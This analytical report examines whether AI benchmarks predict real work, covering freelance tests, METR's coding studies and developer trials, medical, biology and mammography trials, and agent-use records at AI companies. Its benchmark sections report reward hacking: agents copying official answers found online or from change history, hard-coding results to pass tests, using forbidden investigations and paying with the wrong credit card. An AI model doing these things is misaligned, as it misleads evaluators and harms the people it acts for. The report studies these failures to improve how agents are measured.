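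Few people expected the automation rate to rise so quickly. In mid-2026, when the best score was 4.17%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI told HCAMag that she didn't expect "a rapid jump" (*Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*). Fable 5 then reached 15.8%. An automation rate near zero is a poor basis for a forecast, because a model can improve at every part of a project and still deliver nothing that a client would accept. The evaluators had also compared AI deliverables in pairs, and they had preferred the newer models' work all along.

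The gain from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better elicitation as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend at most $30 on a project. The testers now allow up to 24 hours and $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and run the models in the coding software that developers use, with access to more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the first revises it. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes better results to this loop.

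Some failures would count under any standard. Of the failed projects that Scale AI analysed at launch, 36% were incomplete, with truncated videos or missing files, and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files. Other failures depend more on how demanding the client is. Poor quality was the most common fault at launch, affecting 46% of failed projects. One brief asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and evaluators judge the ring against a professional jeweller's work.

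Success on coding tests doesn't carry over to these freelance projects. On the same Scale AI leaderboards, Fable 5.1 scores 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long coding tasks, and 17.92% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests involve multi-step work, so the number of steps alone can't explain the difference. Unlike the coding tasks, many of the freelance projects require the agent to operate design, video or audio software and check how the result looks or sounds.

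Models also did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time-horizon method doesn't suit this work. Transcribing a piece of music can be quick for a skilled person but too hard for the models, yet they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

### The same work under different rules

These tests use such different grading rules that their scores can't be put on one scale. Epoch AI's test, built from its own staff's work, has one of the more lenient rules. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project that required gathering context and using tools. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubric. The table lists this result with the others.

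| Test | What the agent starts with | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Work that staff do regularly, with context to gather | Average share of the rubric | 65% |
| GDPval | A brief and the files it needs | Work that experts rate at least as good as a professional's | About 50% at launch |
| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Work that a reasonable client would accept | 21% |
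| GDPx | A simulated workplace, with about 2,000 files in finance | Passes or partial credit, depending on the field | 12% |
| DAYJOB | A client's tax records | Work that earns at least 95% of the rubric | 10.8% |
| AA-Briefcase | Thousands of emails, chats and data files | Work that meets every criterion | 3% |

The grading rule alone can greatly change a score. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria and a model meets each one 84% of the time, independently of the rest. Its average score is 84%, but it meets all 20 on only about 3% of tasks (0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.03). Which number a buyer should use depends on the job. One wrong figure makes a tax return wrong, but a market report that lacks one chart may still save its reader a day.

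The table's tasks and grading rules both differ, so the table can't show how much each contributes. Separating their effects requires grading the same work under two sets of rules, which METR has done for code in two studies.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early 2025 attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The researchers compared automated test results with a review of everything else that usable code needs. The agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use without changes, because it lacked adequate tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was poorly written.

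METR suspected that the gap comes partly from training models on problems that a program can score. It also suggested that the gap could help explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a time horizon of about an hour, hadn't made experienced developers faster in METR's trial. Both ideas are hypotheses, and 18 tasks are too few to measure the gap precisely.

In the second, larger study, four developers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. They decided whether they would accept (merge) each one into the project's code. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the contributions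 that passed the automated tests.

The share of repairs that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to a daily.dev summary of the study. At that gap, maintainers would accept 36% of the repairs from a model that scored 60% on SWE-bench.

Maintainers also make mistakes, and might reject code they once approved. The researchers therefore mixed human-written repairs into the review without telling the maintainers which were which. If maintainers accept 70% of the human repairs, for example, and 35% of the AI repairs that pass the tests, the AI repairs are accepted half as often as the human ones. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment, so strict reviewing alone doesn't explain it.

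Maintainers rejected some working code because it was badly written, which is a stricter standard than passing the tests. But some of the rejected code broke other parts of the project or failed at its main purpose. In those cases, the agent had made an error that the automated tests missed.

A human contributor would normally get comments from the maintainer and try again, but the agents couldn't, so METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Many of the style problems might disappear after one round of comments. The result still gives reason not to treat a SWE-bench score as the share of repairs that a project could use without further work. That share could be quite different for current agents, which are newer than any in the study.

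Replacing human graders with AI causes a similar problem in tests that a program can't score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to grade work in the Remote Labor Index. The agent opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted one threshold so that the agent's pass rate on four older models matched the 3.3% given by human graders. They then tested the agent on two models they hadn't used to set the threshold.

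| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it predicted their absolute scores poorly. Skill tests often show the same pattern.

The Center for AI Safety attributes the judge's errors to its weakness at using professional software. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model meant to produce the picture was a crude, untextured shape. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at it to notice the problem. A judge that shares a weakness with the AI doing the work will tend to miss the same faults, and a more capable AI may produce faults that are harder to spot.

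Human experts also disagree with each other. On GDPval, two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison has a right answer and each expert independently gets it wrong with probability e, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is (1 − e)² + e², which equals 0.71 when e is about 0.18. A model whose work was always better than the professional's would then score about 82%, and one whose work was always worse would score about 18%. Real disagreements aren't all random errors, since two clients may want different things, but random errors move every score towards 50% and make models look more alike than they are.

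Remote Labor Index evaluators agree more often, 94.4% of the time, but if that figure dates from the launch, it is no higher than chance would give. At launch, the agents failed at least 97.5% of projects, and two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time. The figure gives little idea of how often evaluators agree about work that is nearly good enough, which matters more now that a fifth of the projects pass.

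### Research with no answer key

An AI's research is harder to grade than its video editing, because nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like. In July 2026, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues got around this by using research that people had finished but not yet published. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers about AI provided their main research question. An agent then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power to answer it and write a paper, which those researchers reviewed.

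The authors clearly rejected both papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the researchers spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or made-up data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that.

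The agents also failed in more basic ways. Both stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. They ignored rules about paper length and how often to get an AI review. The AI reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

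This was a demanding standard, and the reviewers may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approach. The organisers are also publicly known as sceptics of explosive AI progress, though they recruited colleagues who disagree with them. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. But the logs contain evidence of a gap in ability that doesn't depend on the reviewers' taste, since an agent that learns of a serious flaw and doesn't fix it, despite having time and money left, has failed by its own standard. Some of these habits might be easy to change with different instructions or software.

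### Faulty tasks and borrowed answers

Realistic tasks are hard to build without mistakes. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro after reviewing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five software developers found 34.1% of them faulty, and a separate review by AI agents and a human researcher found 27.4% faulty, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. In one task, the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

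OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces such faults to the source of the tasks. Problem reports in open-source projects are part of long conversations, and the accompanying tests check one particular repair. A benchmark made from these reports and tests leaves out the conversation and fails any agent that solves the problem another way.

Before the review, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were faulty, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed some of the faulty ones. Some of those tasks had such shallow tests that an incomplete repair could pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June because some models copied the correct repair from the project's change history.

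The replacement raised OpenAI's Codex software running GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, putting it ahead of Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Hidden faults in a realistic benchmark can therefore mislead a buyer about which agent is better, as well as how good each one is.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of what agents do during such tests. The researchers ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, for 21,730 runs in total. They used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs, from three of the benchmarks, for specific kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample of its findings by hand.

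In eight cases the agent found the official answer online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests without doing the calculation. The official agent software for a fourth benchmark, which tests airline customer service, contained actual test questions among its worked examples, so the researchers discarded all of that software's results.

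Faults in the test setup also lowered scores. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle that wasn't part of the job, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused fewer failures than that. On one benchmark, an instruction not to guess led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold correct answers it had found.

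An honest failure and a harmful one can also get the same score. Kapoor and colleagues found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that counts only completed tasks gives such an agent the same zero as one that stops and asks for help, though an employer would prefer the second. AI systems can also reach correct answers by unacceptable means. Scale Labs' *Research to Advance AI* describes a test of 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases, in which up to one in five correct verdicts relied on an investigation that the case authors had forbidden.

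### Whose work the tests cover

Designers of these tests leave out the work that is hardest to package as files. To choose occupations for GDPval, OpenAI started from the highest-paying jobs in large industries and kept those with at least 60% non-physical work. Nursing is included, but writing a good care plan is only the paperwork part of the job. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. GDPx omits government, real estate and insurance because its designers expect the first trillion dollars from AI to come from a few other fields.

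Commercial interests also influence which jobs get a test. The 14 companies that wrote the GDPx tasks sell training data to AI developers, as do Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI. These firms know the professions well, and few others can afford to pay so many experts. But a test that models fail also advertises data that might help them pass. If a developer buys that data, its models may improve faster on the test than at the profession's actual work.

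These benchmarks test even the occupations they cover only through separate assignments, in which someone has already decided what the client needs and written it down. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents for Epoch AI. They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness. But because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, they don't think even high scores would mean that AI could take over a whole profession.

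## Randomised trials of people doing real work with AI

Benchmarks score an AI working alone, but most people who use AI in their jobs do part of the work themselves. They decide what to ask for, check the output, and fix it or throw it away. Researchers use randomised trials to measure uplift, which is how much better or faster people do a task with an AI than without it. They randomly choose who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for, so that the two groups are otherwise alike on average. Then they compare an outcome such as the hours spent or the number of illnesses recognised.

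Trials are slow, and most cover only one generation of models. They can show that level prediction has failed, as when models score very well on tests but help people little. They rarely test rank prediction, because that requires giving several models to similar groups of people and checking whether the higher-scoring models helped more. Of the trials described here, only the one on medical advice compared models.

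### Experienced developers working on their own code

AI slowed people down in METR's best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

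Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any longer than two hours. The developer forecast how long each job would take with and without AI. The study then randomly allowed or barred AI for each job, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long each job took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

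The developers had to list their jobs before the coin flip because AI can inflate looser measures of output. Some earlier field studies counted lines of code or contributions, which can rise without more work getting done if the AI writes longer code or a developer splits one job into several.

The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, but after a correction for this, they still took 19% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, averaging 39% among 34 economists and 38% among 54 machine learning specialists.

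After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long jobs from short ones. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times, even after weeks of using it. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

### Why high benchmark scores didn't make them faster

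Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of them. Its output was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The study had only 16 developers, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

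Simple arithmetic shows how the same AI can slow an expert down and speed a newcomer up. Suppose a job takes a person T minutes by hand. Trying AI first costs c minutes of writing instructions, waiting and checking, and the result is usable with probability q. If the person does the job by hand whenever the AI fails, the expected time is

c + (1 − q)T

so AI saves time only if c is less than qT. Take an AI that succeeds 40% of the time. An expert who needs 60 minutes by hand and spends 30 minutes on the AI attempt will average 66 minutes, which is 10% slower. A newcomer might need five hours by hand, the low end of the gap METR found between maintainers and contractors. Even if instructing and checking the AI takes the newcomer a full hour, the average is four hours, which is 20% faster.

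Other trials fit this pattern. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that in a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, productivity rose by 26% on average, but the gain was concentrated among junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. In an earlier experiment, developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues consider this task unlike most software work and probably similar to much of what the model had trained on.

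Inexperience with the tools doesn't seem to explain the slowdown METR found. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

The slowdown seemed surprising because four months earlier METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. Becker and colleagues point out that self-contained, automatically scored benchmark tasks miss much of what a real project requires. METR later reviewed an agent's work on some of the trial's projects and estimated that even code that passed the tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair.

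The two results also measure different things, because the trial timed people working with an AI, not an AI working alone. Scoring a benchmark automatically takes almost no effort, but a developer has to read the code to find out whether the AI succeeded, and that takes time whether or not the code is good.

In a post about how it presents its findings, METR (2025) wrote that it worried people would take the slowdown as proof that AI tools aren't capable or useful. The trial tested experts using tools from the first half of 2025 on code they knew. The best public models now have time horizons more than twenty times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

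### The follow-up, and the developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) published estimates from the second trial in February.

| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16 people) | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
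| Second trial, returning (10 people) | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47 people) | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both confidence intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers that trial's data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the returning developers went from slower with AI to faster.

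Developers' reluctance to work without AI affected the results by changing who took part and which jobs they included. Some declined to join because the trial would have made them do half their work by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more of them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some jobs out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

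Suppose a developer has ten jobs. Eight take five hours each, with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without AI but two hours each with it. All ten would take 80 hours without AI and 44 with it, a saving of 45%. If the developer enters only the eight five-hour jobs in the trial, the measured saving will be zero.

Other problems arose after jobs were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish the jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people abandon the slowest of these jobs, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran agents also found it hard to say how long a job took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

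METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than the estimates. This assumes that developers could tell which jobs AI would speed up. In the first trial, they thought AI had sped them up when it hadn't, so it may not have sped up some of the jobs they held back. Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it calls the trial very weak evidence of how much.

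This problem gets worse as AI improves, because such a trial needs people who are willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer, rather than each job, to work with or without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular jobs but would make it even harder to recruit those who rely on AI most.

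Even in a perfect trial, the measured uplift depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, at an hour each. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes six hours, an uplift of 33%. But the engineer may keep spending four hours on code and produce eight pieces. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.

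Under METR's assumptions, the gain in value lies between the gain measured on the old work and the gain measured on the new work. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pieces of code, it rises by 41%. The gap between the two measures is much wider when AI makes coding five times faster and each piece of code used to take five hours. The gain is then 67% on the old work and 200% on the new. A trial of jobs that people would have done anyway comes closest to the lower figure. People who report their own gains may be thinking of work they would never have attempted without AI.

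METR's *Investigación*, which lists its research up to August 2026, includes no newer developer trial. More recent figures come from other kinds of evidence, and self-reports are still far higher than measured effects. METR spent 11 weeks examining AI development at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In informal polls, staff with access to the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Over the past year, Anthropic's models had improved at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

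### Members of the public seeking medical advice

The developers could at least recognise good code, but people who ask an AI about their symptoms usually can't judge the answer and may not know which symptoms to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how much this matters in a study of 1,298 people in the UK.

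Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Each participant chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based that choice on. Three groups each used a different AI model. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, and most of them relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

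When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the participants using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

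The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024 using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are all very old models now.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chooses the right action when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

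When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. An exam measures only this rate. The transcripts show that the models named a relevant condition in 69% of their conversations with participants, on average. Participants then listed a relevant condition only half as often as the models had mentioned one, which brought the final rate down to 34%.

Much of the first loss came from people leaving information out of their messages. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message lacked information that the model needed. Participants supplied more of it later in only seven of those 16. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

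The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers also tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that matched the conditions in their scenarios. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

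Bean and colleagues also tried having a second AI play the patient, which developers sometimes do because it is cheaper than testing medical chatbots with real people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. An AI patient presumably describes its symptoms more completely than a worried person does, so the simulation leaves out the incomplete descriptions that caused problems for real people.

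The trial tested only three models, so it offers little evidence on whether benchmark scores predict how models rank on real tasks, and that evidence isn't encouraging. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when given the full scenario. It was the best at naming them in conversation, though the margins of error overlap, yet its users identified the fewest conditions.

The participants acted out a written case for £2.25. Real patients feel the pain and have more reason to describe it carefully, but they are also more frightened. Newer models may also be better at prompting users for missing details, so incomplete descriptions would matter less. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better exam scores will bring better results for users. Their trial gives no reason to assume so, because the models could already identify nearly all the relevant conditions, so more medical knowledge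 could have helped little.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, models were beating specialists on questions about laboratory work. The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology experiments, and test-takers must select every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Governments and AI companies worry that such models could help untrained people do dangerous biology, so it matters whether the knowledge carries over to work in the lab.

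*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. The group gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of tasks that together stand in for producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety filters that normally block risky requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work.

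Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the main result shows no benefit from AI.

The result doesn't rule out a benefit either, because so few people succeeded in either group. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 9%, a trial would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect it reliably. Hong and colleagues therefore also looked at how far people got. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group.

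Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for models of that generation.

During the trial, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful than they had at first, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

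A second experiment suggests that the difficulty in Active Site's trial lay in the laboratory work and not in using AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based biology tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices with AI outperformed both experts and novices with only the internet. The groups were small, with ten people from outside science and engineering doing the written tests and 47 with a technical background doing the programming tasks. A novice can pass on the model's answer to a test question, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry it out by hand.

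In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) also distinguish skill from knowledge, and argue that skill is often the main barrier for an untrained person in biology. A virologist who scores worse than o3 on the written test has spent years acquiring both. The test is a reasonable guide to a virologist's laboratory ability because people usually acquire knowledge and skill together, whereas a novice with o3 has the knowledge without the practice.

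### Breast screening, where a narrow skill did carry over

Finding signs of cancer in an X-ray image is a narrow skill, but AI with this skill brought a clear practical benefit in a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the full results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, with no more false alarms, compared with 73.8% for the usual practice of two radiologists reading each set of images. Interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to an ecancer report on the trial (January 2026).

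The benefit looks smaller on the outcome that matters more to patients. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which screening has often missed, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Suppose 100 women in the group without AI had cancer. Screening found about 74 of the cancers, and the other 26 were found between screenings. With AI, the number found between screenings falls by 12% to about 23. If those 23 are the 19.5% that screening missed, screening must have found about 95. So screening with AI found roughly 21 more cancers, but only three fewer were found between screenings. Some of the other 18 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them early may have helped. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

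The gain in detection is still real, but not every trial of AI in radiology has found one. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which the AI alone did better than radiologists working with or without its help, but its skill at reading images wasn't enough to make them more accurate.

One likely reason for the difference is how the AI was used. In the Swedish trial, the software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas on the images. Part of the benefit therefore came from directing attention to the riskiest cases, which didn't require a radiologist to decide how far to trust the software's advice. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two studies also differ in software, diseases and design.

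### What separates the cases

AI helped most where it had a skill that people lacked and they could use its output with little extra work. Radiologists sometimes overlook small tumours, which the AI is good at spotting. It received the same images as the radiologists, so nobody had to describe the patient's condition to it. A trained person handled everything that followed.

The other trials each lacked part of this. The developers in METR's trial already wrote code quickly in projects they knew, so the AI saved them little time and gave them more to check. The medical participants lacked the knowledge the models had, but they couldn't describe their case fully or recognise the right answer. The laboratory novices could get instructions but still had to learn to carry them out.

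This explains why the same test score can come with a large benefit in one setting and none in another. A model's score on medical questions is a good guide to how much it will help a user held back by a lack of medical knowledge, but a poor one when the user mainly needs help deciding what to mention, judging the answer or doing something by hand, because the test doesn't measure any of those.

The explanation came after the results, and four sets of trials in such different fields can't prove it. Researchers could test it by keeping the model fixed and changing the rest of the set-up. For example, they could have one group of patients describe their symptoms freely and another answer a doctor's standard list of questions first. If the list closed most of the gap between 34% and 95%, the models' exam scores would be a fair measure of what they could contribute, and the conversation would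 be what needed fixing.

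## Records of AI use at work

Randomised trials are getting harder to run, but AI companies can also use as evidence the records their own researchers leave when they give work to agents. These records cover work that somebody needed done, whatever form it took. However, they have no control group, the researchers choose which jobs to hand over, and the companies that publish the figures also sell the agents.

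### How OpenAI counts successes

In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

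OpenAI's human times are all estimates, unlike most of METR's. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many of the open-ended jobs, on which models tend to do worst. An AI classifier may also pass bad work, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* mentions that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

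In November, OpenAI extended the series to October with an updated method and counted only successes without human intervention. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Those rates leave out work that agents finished with some help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of the longer tasks alone, agents and people together would have completed over 70%. The share that needed help had probably fallen by then, so the true figure may be lower.

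The difference also explains how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still fail most day-long tasks without human help.

### The same agents at different jobs

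Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The highest and lowest rates in the table cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without human help |
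|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

These agents work for one company, and their benchmark scores are much the same whichever job they do. A single success rate predicted from those scores would be badly wrong for some of the jobs. Even 52%, the midpoint between the top and bottom rows, is 27 points off for both. Some of the spread may come from length, if monitoring jobs are shorter than coding jobs, but a company deciding which work to hand over would need more than length to explain it.

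OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the company's main support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. People seem to be getting usable answers from the agents, which gives some independent support for the high rate for technical questions.

Researchers also value agents that fail more than half the time. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a 2024 model plus a mid-career engineer's help. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much AI helped them, so these respondents may also be overestimating the agents' value.

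They aren't absurd, though. An agent saves time on a three-hour job if briefing it and checking its work take less than 83 minutes, or 46% of the three hours, by the same arithmetic that explained the slowdown in that trial. With ten minutes of briefing and checking, the job takes a person 107 minutes on average instead of 180. With 90 minutes, it takes 187. Staff at OpenAI complain about "AI slop" that they have to review closely, so some jobs must take longer with an agent than without one.

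Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings by Claude. It covers all the research work that Anthropic measured, whereas OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so OpenAI's figure does not show the share of its total research that agents do.

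### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

Ramez Naam uses this sort of data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 and 41 times longer, at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google.

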